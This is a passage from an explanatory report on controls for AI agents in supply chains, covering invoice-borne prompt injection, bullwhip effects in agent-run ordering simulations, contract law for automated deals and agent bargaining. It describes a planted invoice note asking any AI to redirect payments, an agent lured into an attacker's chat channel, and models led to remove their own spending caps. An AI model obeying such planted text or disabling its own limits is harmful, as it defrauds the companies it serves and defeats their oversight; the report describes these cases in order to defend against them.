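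**A fresh context for each partner.** A model's context is all the text available to it while it works. If the agent starts with a fresh context for each partner, a note planted by one supplier can't influence how it treats another, and it can't reveal one customer's prices to the next. Instructions to keep secrets are much weaker protection. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tests, despite explicit privacy instructions.

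Any memory that the agent saves between jobs needs the same separation, because the instruction in *Share-Borne AI Virus* survived in saved memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also tested a filter that screened text before an assistant saved it. The filter caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. With separate contexts, the agent no longer remembers past dealings, so other software has to supply the relevant history. To compare suppliers, the company needs another step that uses only the checked fields from each quote.

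**Refusing partner-supplied addresses.** An agent should not open a web address or move to a new messaging channel just because a partner's text suggests it. Reid and colleagues recommend restricting the agent to a list of approved services. They describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which a planted instruction made an agent set up a new chat connection, and the agent then answered messages from an attacker. An approved list would also have blocked the outside service in the *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments. However, it will also block genuine links that haven't been approved. If a supplier moves its invoices to a new website, the agent can't download them until someone approves the address.

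### One invoice with a hostile note

Suppose a buyer orders 60 cases at $40 each, for a total of $2,400. The supplier delivers all 60 and emails a PDF invoice for $2,445, which includes a $45 handling charge that nobody agreed to. A note at the bottom, addressed to any AI system that reads it, asks for payment into a new bank account. It gives a web address for confirming the change and asks for the same treatment of future invoices. (The example is invented.)

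1. The buyer's invoice format has no field for notes or bank details. An EDI invoice in this format would have left the note out, but the PDF has to go to a reading model.
2. The reading model sees the note and might obey it. However, it can return only the invoice number, order number, quantity, unit price, other charges and total.
3. The payment software accepts a bank account only from the supplier record and a quantity only from the warehouse's own count. It therefore prepares a payment for 60 cases to the existing account.
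4. The agent starts the next invoice with a fresh context and no memory of the note, so the request about future invoices has no effect.
5. The web address is not on the approved list, so the agent can't open it.

None of the five controls would stop the $45 charge. The format allows other charges because freight costs vary, and the buyer's software accepts differences of up to 2%, or $48 on this order. If the supplier added the same charge to 200 invoices a year, the buyer would lose $9,000. A plausibility check on the supplier's total charges might catch this.

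A false quantity could also get through if the quantity on the receipt came from the supplier's ship notice, as in the earlier three-way match. The software might label the figure "warehouse receipt" even though the supplier wrote it. To prevent this, the label has to record who first supplied the number, not just which document it came from last.

Staff can also undo the protection by accident. Suppose the software forwards the note to an accounts clerk, who checks the new bank account by calling the phone number on the invoice. An attacker who wrote the note may answer the call and confirm the change. The clerk should use the number already in the supplier record.

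## Limiting orders and feedback between automated companies

A genuine order for the wrong quantity passes every identity check and contains no text for an injection filter to catch. Orders can also do harm when none of them looks wrong, because each company reacts sensibly to its customer's latest order and together these reactions produce large swings in what a factory has to make. Both problems call for limits on order quantities, which ordinary software can enforce whatever an agent decides.

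### The bullwhip effect and its causes

Supply-chain researchers call the growth of order swings from retailer to wholesaler to manufacturer the bullwhip effect. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than shoppers' demand could explain, according to Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. Some earlier research had blamed poor judgement. Lee and colleagues showed mathematically that companies making the best decisions for themselves can produce the effect too, so a more capable ordering agent won't necessarily remove it. They identify four causes:

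- Forecasts based on orders. After a good week, a retailer replaces what it sold and adds extra stock in case sales stay high. Its supplier sees only the larger order and adds a margin of its own.
- Shortages. If a supplier divides scarce goods in proportion to orders, each customer gains by ordering more than it needs.
- Batches. Companies save up their needs for one large order, often at the same time as everyone else. Some manufacturers received more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.
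- Changing prices. Customers stock up during a discount and then order little until the next one.

AI agents could make batching worse. Suppose five shops each sell 20 cases a day, five days a week, and each orders once a week. If they order on different days, their supplier receives orders for 100 cases a day. If all five use the same vendor's agent, and it orders every Monday by default, the supplier receives orders for 500 cases on Monday and none on the other days. The supplier can prevent this by giving each customer its own ordering day. It can also remove the incentive to exaggerate orders by dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers.

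### How much forecasting adds

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, worked out how much of the effect comes from forecasts and delivery times. In their model, a retailer averages its sales over the last p periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L times that average. L is the delivery time plus one period, as Simchi-Levi, one of the four researchers, explains in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. The result is a minimum for the growth in variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

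order variance / demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The derivation, which Chen, Drezner and colleagues also give in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter, is short. Each order replaces the last period's sales and adds any change in the target. When a new sales figure enters the average, the oldest one drops out, so the target changes by L/p times the difference between them:

order = (1 + L/p) × newest sales − (L/p) × oldest sales

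If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of orders is [(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²] times the variance of sales, which multiplies out to the formula. Many companies also adjust their safety stock as sales vary. This adds to the swings in orders, so the formula gives only a minimum.

For a retailer that orders weekly, waits one week for delivery (L = 2) and averages four weeks of sales (p = 4), the formula gives 2.5. The table shows three such companies after a single week in which shoppers buy 140 units instead of the usual 100.

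| Company placing the order | Highest and lowest order if each sees only its customer's orders | Variance ratio | Highest and lowest order if all see shop sales | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 160 and 80 | 2.5 | 160 and 80 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 190 and 40 | At least 6.25 | 180 and 60 | 5 |
| Manufacturer | 235 and −35 | At least 15.6 | 200 and 40 | 8.5 |

When each company sees only its customer's orders, the ratios multiply to 15.6 (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). This is a minimum because one week's orders now depend on earlier ones, and following the rule exactly gives about 24. When all three companies see shop sales, their L values add up to 6 and the formula gives 8.5. Sharing sales data therefore reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, even if every company uses the same forecast.

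The order for −35 units is possible because the model makes the simplifying assumption that companies can return unwanted goods for free. Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in their simulations. The assumption that sales are independent matters more. If a good week tends to follow another good week, the swings grow less than the formula suggests.

The formula also shows that software that orders more often needs to average more past sales figures to keep the ratio low. Suppose the retailer's new software orders every day instead of every week. With the same one-week delivery time, L is now 8 days. If the software still averages the last four figures, now four days of sales, the minimum ratio rises from 2.5 to 13. If it averages the last 28 days, the minimum ratio is only about 1.7.

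### AI agents in the Beer Game

Language models don't follow a fixed formula, so researchers have tested them in simulated supply chains. The best-known simulation is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees how much customers order, and the players can't talk to each other. Storing a case costs 0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer costs 1.00. Orders take a week to arrive and deliveries take two. Customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks, then 8 a week.

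*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents playing all four roles with more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. In a 20-week game, the best set-up of agents had an average cost of 652, 80% below the student teams' average of 3,207. But a few very bad games greatly raised the students' average. Their costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, even after the researchers excluded a team that reached 208,920. The best set-up's average was about 62% below the median team's cost of 1,735 and only 6% below the best team's.

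The agents were also inconsistent. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand and instructions. With GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927, but the worst run cost 8,644. Differences between runs were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory and over time, a pattern the researchers call the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents were creating the swings. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and using its most common answer did not help, which suggests that the problem lay in how the agents ordered and not just in random variation in their answers.

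Two changes made a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, much more reliable:

| Set-up | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | About 1,240 | 12% | About 1,570 |
| Training on the whole chain's costs | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training worked best, but it used cost data from all four companies, which independent companies seldom share. When the researchers trained each agent only on its own company's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A spending cap is easier to adopt because a company can impose it alone. However, the researchers set the cap at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real company would have to estimate demand.

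Showing every agent the current customer demand cut average costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

Placing a single order well doesn't guarantee good results in a supply chain. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIM-Bench* that GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model could overcome common human biases when ordering for one selling period, but did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect.

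### MANGO Arena

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small, recent models in a supply chain with a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. Customers wanted 9 to 15 units per period for 12 periods. Each model played six games, and in three of them a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods. On average, the variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. At a ratio of 179, typical swings in orders were about 13 times as large as those in customer demand.

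For comparison, a textbook ordering formula also amplified demand, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. The agents usually did worse than the formula at the retailer but not always further up the chain.

Much of the agents' amplification came from batching orders. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, although the game charged no fixed cost per order. One retailer run by Luna ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Customers still received at least 94% of what they wanted in every game, so a retailer that tracks only how well it serves customers could miss the problems it causes its suppliers.

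The game capped each order at 60 units, the capacity of one truck. This was five times the average customer demand, and the cap never blocked an order from the AI agents. The software blocked nine of their 864 decisions, eight because the company could not pay and one because the order exceeded the supplier's capacity. A cap set that far above normal demand may prevent a disaster, but it doesn't reduce ordinary swings in orders.

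Some of the zero orders came from failed calls to the model. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls produced no usable answer, and the software recorded each as an order for zero units. A real ordering system could make the same mistake. It should instead treat a missing answer as a fault and continue with the last approved plan until someone fixes the fault.

When Amar repeated games with the same model and the same customer demand, the results sometimes differed widely. In one game with GPT-6 Luna, the supplier's variance ratio was 8.0 in the first run and 134.2 in the second, with no failed calls in either.

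### When a storm warning makes things worse

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) gave agents a reason to order more. Their simulated chain has a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and an overseas factory, with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, all four companies learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, the estimate changes to 70% or 30%. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer must order extra stock on day 11 or 12 to receive it before the possible closure.

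A simple rule is to order enough extra stock to cover the expected loss. The importer loses about 12 units in three days without deliveries, so a 50% chance of that justifies ordering 6 extra. The chains run by three of the four models ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a chain that followed this rule. Their retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, though the port doesn't supply them directly. The table compares the results with those of a fixed ordering rule that covers half the expected loss, and only at the importer.

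| Orders placed by | Cost with no warning and no closure | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Only the two Claude models' cost increases are clearly not due to chance, since their costs rose in all ten customer demand sequences the researchers tried. Sonnet largely ignored goods already on the way and kept ordering while the port was closed. When the storm did hit, its wholesaler drained the stock of the importer, which then fell far behind on deliveries. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the four models' losses, so a company that tests its agents only on real disruptions would miss much of the problem.

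In normal weather, orders from all four models varied less than customer demand at every company, the opposite of the result in MANGO Arena. The two studies used different models and game rules. Joo and colleagues told every agent how customer demand varied, while in MANGO Arena only the retailer saw a forecast. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

The studies agree that a fixed formula usually gave better results for the whole supply chain than the agents did. A company could therefore leave routine restocking to a formula and use an agent for what formulas can't do, such as reading a supplier's email about a delay.

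### What a few simulated runs can't show

MANGO Arena used three seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's random events, such as customer demand. The typhoon study used ten demand sequences, and the Beer Game tests used 30 runs of one demand pattern. If an agent places a ruinous order in one run out of 20 on average, three runs would miss the problem 86% of the time, ten runs 60% of the time, and 30 runs 21% of the time.

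More runs would not show how often this happens in business, because the simulated companies sell one product, buy from one supplier and have no staff to question a strange order. Real companies have other suppliers and planning software, but also thousands of products and more ways to make mistakes. The simulations are good evidence that agents can over-order, batch their orders and behave differently under the same conditions, but a company can't use them to decide where to set its limits. For that, it needs to test its own agents many times on its own past sales.

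### Checking a stock report before acting on it

The false stock report in the earlier VMI example was for 70 units, when the retailer had 700. A supplier can catch this error with a simple plausibility check:

expected stock = previous stock + receipts − sales

Suppose the previous day's stock was 750 units, nothing arrived and the retailer sold 50. The expected figure is 750 − 50 = 700, so a report of 70 leaves 630 units unexplained, or nearly 13 days of sales. If the supplier allows a difference of 50 units, its software holds the report, keeps 700 as the working figure and requests a new count from the retailer. The supplier therefore doesn't ship the 930 unwanted units. The same check catches a report of 3,000 units when the expected figure is 300, an error that would otherwise stop deliveries until the shelf was empty.

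A cap on shipment size would have missed the false report. This supplier restocks to 1,000 units once stock falls below 400, so its normal shipments are all larger than 600 and one of 930 looks ordinary.

The check depends on accurate sales data. An EDI stock report can include sales, but the same agent may have written both the stock and sales figures. An agent trying to get more stock could report sales of 680 units, which would match the false stock figure of 70. The supplier should also compare reported sales with their usual level. Better still, it could get sales data from the retailer's tills without going through the agent.

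Small errors can also add up. If the agent understates stock by another 40 units every day, each report falls within the 50-unit tolerance, but after ten days the reported figure is 400 units too low. The supplier can prevent this by starting its calculation from the last physical count instead of the previous day's report. The gap then reaches 80 units on the second day and triggers the check.

Some differences have ordinary causes, such as theft, damage or a delivery that staff record a day late. If the check allowed no difference at all, it would hold so many reports that people would stop investigating them. The retailer should run the same check before sending its report, because it can look at its own shelves and correct the figure before the supplier acts.

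### Caps on orders

In the earlier weekend example, a customer's agent repeated its order every hour from Friday evening to Monday morning. The supplier capped the size of each order but not the number of orders. The table shows what two further limits would do.

| Limits in force | Orders accepted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases per order | 62 | $1,240,000 |
| Also 1,500 cases in any 24 hours | 9 | $180,000 |
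| Also an automatic stop at the first order above the daily cap | 3 | $60,000 |

A daily cap also prevents an agent from getting around the per-order cap by splitting a large order into several small ones. With VMI, the supplier has to cap its own shipments. For the product in the stock example, which sells 50 units a day, a limit of 1,000 units in any 12 days would allow a normal delivery but would have blocked the unwanted shipment of 930. The retailer still had 700 units in stock, so it must have received its last delivery, of more than 600 units, about six days earlier, and the two shipments together exceed 1,000.

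The buyer needs caps too, since a supplier can't see what the buyer's agent orders elsewhere. If one supplier rejects an order, the agent may place it with another, so the buyer should cap its total purchases of each product across all suppliers. The *I-HITL* tests showed that planted instructions can lead a model to remove its own cap, so software outside the agent must enforce the cap, and the agent must not have permission to change it.

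### Limits on change between periods

A fixed cap on order size that is high enough for the Christmas season is too high for February, but a limit on how far an order may differ from recent ones adjusts automatically. Lee and colleagues describe contracts with such limits in the computer and retail industries. A buyer sends its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later it may change the forecast by up to 30%, and after another four weeks by up to 15%. The third forecast is a binding order. A buyer that starts at 1,000 units can therefore order between 595 and 1,495, and the supplier can plan for that range from the start.

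Even with a percentage limit, an agent that may raise its order by 25% each week can order more than nine times the original quantity after ten weeks, so the company also needs a fixed cap. The percentage limit should compare each order with the average order over several periods, because a percentage of the last order is meaningless if that order was zero. This would often happen with agents that order in batches, like those in MANGO Arena.

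Basing forecasts on a longer period of sales also limits how much orders vary, without blocking any orders. In the weekly example, averaging 12 weeks of sales instead of four lowers the minimum variance ratio from 2.5 to about 1.4. But the forecast also responds more slowly, taking 12 weeks to catch up fully if sales permanently double.

### Delays and automatic stops

A delay gives someone a chance to cancel a mistaken order before goods move. For example, the supplier could hold any order above twice the customer's usual quantity until a person has reviewed it, and process the rest immediately. Holding every order would be a mistake because longer waits increase the bullwhip effect. In the weekly example, an extra week of waiting raises the minimum variance ratio from 2.5 to about 3.6. A delay can also make an urgent order arrive too late. In the typhoon simulation, an importer that held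 its extra order from day 11 to day 13 would have received it after the port had closed.

Automatic stops are for faults that continue while nobody is watching. Useful triggers include:

- an order above the daily cap
- the same order repeated more often than the customer has ever repeated one before
- two stock reports in a row that fail the reconciliation
- orders that rise for several periods while sales stay flat
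- a missing or unreadable answer from the agent

A stop should affect as little as possible. If one product's orders look wrong, the software can hold those orders and let the others through instead of cutting the whole link. For the affected product, it can switch to a fixed formula or the average of recent weeks, because stopping deliveries altogether would certainly cause a shortage when an excess is only suspected.

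The supplier should also tell the customer why it is holding an order. If the customer's agent sees only that the order is unconfirmed, it may conclude that the goods are scarce and order more, from this supplier or others. Lee and colleagues note that buyers exaggerate their orders in response to imaginary shortages as well as real ones, and that sharing stock and production information reduces this. A reply such as "held for a quantity check, stock available" could prevent a second, larger order.

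### When limits are too tight

Suppose a shop sells 50 bottles of sunscreen a day and its software can order at most 60 a day. A heatwave raises demand to 80. If the shop has 300 bottles in stock, its stock falls by 20 a day and runs out after 15 days. From then on it misses 20 sales a day, even if its supplier has a full warehouse.

A limit on change can cause the same shortage. If the shop may raise its weekly order by only 10% at a time, it needs five weeks to get from 350 bottles to the 560 it now sells, and its stock runs out by the end of the second week. (Both calculations ignore delivery time, which would bring the shortage forward.)

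Steady orders are therefore not a goal in themselves. They help the factory, but the retailer's stock must then absorb changes in demand, and according to *Designing replenishment rules in a two-echelon supply chain*, this can worsen customer service. Chen and Samroengraja show in *Order volatility and supply chain costs* that a restocking method that makes orders less volatile doesn't necessarily lower the supply chain's total costs.

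The best way to choose a limit is to replay past orders through it. Suppose a supplier received 5,000 genuine orders last year. If a proposed limit would have held 40 of them for review, staff could have checked each one properly, but if it would have held 1,000, they would probably have started approving orders without reading them. The supplier should also replay known mistakes, such as duplicate orders and missing digits, to see how many the limit would have caught.

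Limits based on past orders won't allow for every future surge, so someone must be able to raise them quickly, including at weekends if the link runs then. A temporary increase for a heatwave or a promotion should have an end date. Otherwise the higher limit may still be in force months later, when an agent mistakenly adds a zero to an order.

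## Controlling negotiations and binding commitments

Limits on order quantities don't cover everything an agent can agree to. An agent that negotiates may promise a price, a delivery date or a penalty for lateness, and quantity limits won't stop it from agreeing to a bad price on an order of ordinary size. If the other company relies on the promise, the agent's company may have to keep it or pay to get out of it.

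### How a message becomes an obligation

A contract generally forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. On an EDI link, the purchase order is usually the offer and the supplier's acknowledgment is the acceptance. A supplier can also accept some orders by shipping the goods. A reply that changes the price or quantity is usually a new offer.

Agents that negotiate in free text have no document numbers to mark these steps. Courts generally judge a message by how the recipient could reasonably have understood it, whatever the sender intended. If a supplier quotes a price and the buyer's agent replies "That works, please go ahead", the buyer has probably accepted, even if its staff regarded the conversation as preliminary. Two companies can avoid this doubt by agreeing that only a confirmation in a set format binds them.

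Backing out of a deal costs more as the other company starts to carry out its side. The table shows this for an invented order of ten customised servers.

| Stage | What happens | What the buyer may owe if it backs out |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The buyer's agent asks for a price | Nothing |
| Offer | The supplier's agent quotes $950 each | Nothing |
| Acceptance | The buyer's agent accepts | The supplier's lost profit |
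| Preparation | The supplier orders special parts | Also the cost of parts it can't reuse |
| Delivery | The servers arrive | The full price, unless they are faulty or the supplier takes them back |

The best time to correct a mistake in an accepted order is before the supplier starts preparing it. The buyer may have a day to do this if people handle the order, but only a few seconds if the supplier's system orders parts automatically.

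### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Suppose the supplier's agent drops a digit and offers the ten servers at $95 each. The buyer's agent accepts within a second, and no employee of either company has seen the price.

In the United States, this can still be a contract. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under its central rule, which the Massachusetts General Court enacted as *Section 14*, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Act dates from 1999, but its definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to include an AI agent. According to its official comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and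 use the machine. The supplier therefore can't escape the deal just because nobody intended to charge $95.

Section 10 of the Act deals with errors, but it gives the supplier little help. If an individual makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, for example by typing 1,000 instead of 100, the section lets them withdraw under certain conditions, such as giving prompt notice. It does not protect a company whose own agent makes the error.

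Another rule in section 10 is more useful between companies. It applies when they have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, such as comparing every price with the catalogue. If one company follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the second would have caught by following it. Without such a procedure, the supplier has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which may help if the buyer had reason to know that the price was wrong.

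The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs, as often happens with language models.

The Model Law also prevents a company from denying a contract solely because no person reviewed it. If the two companies have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action an agent's message is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected. The company that built the agent is therefore not automatically responsible for the deal. The official guide, UNCITRAL (2025), lists factors that can identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who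 controlled its settings and who benefited.

An optional article deals with unexpected actions. The buyer can't rely on the $95 offer if both of these are true:

- the supplier could not reasonably have expected its agent to make the offer
- the buyer knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it

A price 90% below the usual one probably meets both conditions. A mistaken offer of $890 probably fails the second, because it looks like an ordinary discount. UNCITRAL explains that the article also covers unexpected output caused by a third party's interference. It might therefore help a company whose agent followed a planted instruction, but only if the other company should have noticed that something was wrong. Countries can leave this article out, and companies can agree on a different rule in their contract.

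In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied existing contract law to trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a related change to the program that placed most of the exchange's market-making orders. That program could no longer get prices from outside the exchange, and the exchange soon had too few orders.

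B2C2's programmer had prepared for an empty market by setting a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

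The court ruled for B2C2 on breach of contract, by a majority of four judges, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Both programs had worked as their programmers intended. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would function properly, but the majority held that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

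Even if the mistake had been about a term, the contract would have been void only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. Because no person took part in the trades, the court looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he set out to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he set the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2. The outcome might have been different if he had written a rule to exploit other traders' typing errors.

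Quoine had also posted a notice on its website warning that it might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the court held that the notice gave it no contractual right to do so. A company that wants the right to cancel its agent's mistaken deals should therefore put that right in the contract.

The judgment covers only deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. B2C2's programmer chose the number 10, and a court could ask him why. An AI agent may choose a price during a negotiation that no employee considered in advance. A court might examine what the person who wrote the agent's instructions knew, or what the staff running the agent learned before the deal closed. It is less clear what a court should do if the agent's log contains the words "this price is probably an error" and nobody has read them. UNCITRAL considered a rule on a company's state of mind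 but decided to leave the question to judges. Until the law is clearer, it is sensible to instruct the agent to query a suspicious price before accepting it.

European rules were still under discussion in the most recent documents. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the UN model law or to publish recommendations and voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, whose governing bodies had not approved the May version.

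### How AI agents bargain

Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether agents make good deals in a simulated supply chain. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the seller doesn't. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree.

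When demand is high, the best quantity is 80 units. These cost the seller $2,400 to make and bring the buyer about $4,560 on average, since some units may go unsold. The available surplus is the difference, about $2,160, and the payment determines who gets it. At $3,480, each company earns about $1,080. (These sums follow from the study's prices and demand figures.)

The study's main results come from 2,160 of its 9,840 negotiations, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 rounds in a theoretical benchmark of perfectly rational bargaining.

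Extra rounds add almost no delay if each one takes seconds, but they can add hours if a person must approve each one. If every round waits four hours for a manager's approval, 2.98 rounds take about 12 hours and 1.25 rounds take five. A company can avoid most of this delay by letting the agent exchange non-binding proposals and requiring approval only for the final deal.

Buyers received 53.5% of the surplus overall, but their share varied widely by model provider. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. It reached 91% with Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max.

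The same model was on both sides of these negotiations, so the shares don't show which model to choose. When the strongest models from different providers negotiated with each other, Gemini 3 Pro did best, taking 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, so its high share as a buyer when negotiating with itself partly reflected weak selling.

The agents' patience mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers told each agent how much value a deal would lose with each extra round, for itself and for the other side. Buyers received about 71% of the surplus when delay hurt the seller much more, and 40% when it hurt the buyer much more. A company can change how patient its agent is by editing a line in the agent's instructions. The effect may be smaller in real negotiations because the agents in the study knew exactly how patient the other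 side was.

The most worrying failures were deals that lost money for one side. Agents were instructed to reject these, yet they made up 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models from each provider, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. In most of them, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Ordinary software can check the expected profit before a deal closes. The study deliberately left out such checks, so its failure rates apply to the models alone, not to a complete procurement system.

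An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents stay within a budget when they bargain over real cars, homes and electronic devices. Buyers had a budget and sellers knew the wholesale cost. The models, which included GPT-3.5, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, so the rates below are poor estimates for current agents.

| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
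|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Better negotiators did not always keep to their budgets more reliably. The best negotiator overall, o3, exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, including in tests where it was below the seller's cost and the right decision was to walk away.

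Weaker models also got worse deals from stronger ones. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 itself did, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less when selling to it. These figures cover only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Liang and Xu likewise found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took a larger share in either role, but that general ability didn't reliably predict which model would gain when the two came from different providers. A company should test its agent against several models, in the role it will have.

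Giving a buying agent a larger budget can raise the price it pays, even if it stays within that budget. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with larger budgets obtained smaller discounts, though partly because a buyer with little money can complete only the cheap deals. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed price. It is safer to give the agent a target price and keep the real limit in separate software, so that the agent cannot reveal it.

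### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent that exceeds its authority because of a badly designed check. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. During that time, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

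To see where each control would act, suppose the events happen like this (the days and the final price are invented):

1. On Monday morning, the agent reads its limit of $20,000 and contacts the supplier's agent.
2. On Wednesday, the manager lowers the limit to $10,000 in the company's access system.
3. On Thursday at 3 p.m., the supplier's agent offers the servers for $14,500, and the buyer's agent accepts.
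4. On Friday at 4 p.m., the supplier ships them.

The buyer would probably have no legal way out of the contract. Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can be formed without human review. The Model Law's article on unexpected actions wouldn't help either, because the supplier had no reason to suspect that $14,500 was too much. Reid and colleagues conclude that the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

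| Control | When it acts | Effect on the $14,500 deal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh authority check | Thursday, just before acceptance | Blocks it | Usually under a second |
| Structured confirmation by both sides | Thursday, before either side commits | Stops it only if someone or something compares the total with the new limit | Seconds, or longer if a person reads it |
| Human approval above $5,000 | Thursday, before acceptance | The manager can reject it | Minutes to days |
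| 24-hour cancellation period | Thursday 3 p.m. to Friday 3 p.m. | The buyer can cancel if someone notices in time | Up to 24 hours |

**The fresh authority check** is the cheapest control and the best fit for this failure. Software outside the agent should look up the current limit and refuse to send an acceptance above it. If the access system is offline, the software should wait, even though the supplier's offer may expire. The software should also count other open deals toward the limit, because otherwise two agents negotiating separate $8,000 purchases could each pass a $10,000 check and together spend $16,000.

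This check can only enforce the limit on record. If the manager had not noticed the mistake until Friday morning, the check would have compared the $14,500 purchase with the recorded $20,000 limit on Thursday and allowed it.

In a structured confirmation, each agent sends the final terms in the same fixed fields, such as model number, quantity, total price and delivery date. Here both confirmations would list $14,500, so they would match and the deal would go ahead. The confirmation is better at catching misunderstandings. If the buyer's version includes three years of technical support and the supplier's doesn't, the software can stop the deal before the missing support causes a dispute. If the companies agree to use the confirmation as an error-detection procedure, section 10 of UETA could also protect a company that follows it when the other doesn't.

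How well human approval works depends heavily on the threshold. A $5,000 threshold would have sent the deal to the manager, who knew about the new limit, while a $15,000 threshold would have let it through. A lower threshold catches more mistakes, but the review work grows quickly. Suppose agents close 1,000 deals a month and each review takes ten minutes. If 60 deals exceed a $5,000 threshold, reviewing them takes 10 hours a month. If 700 exceed a $500 threshold, it takes about 117 hours.

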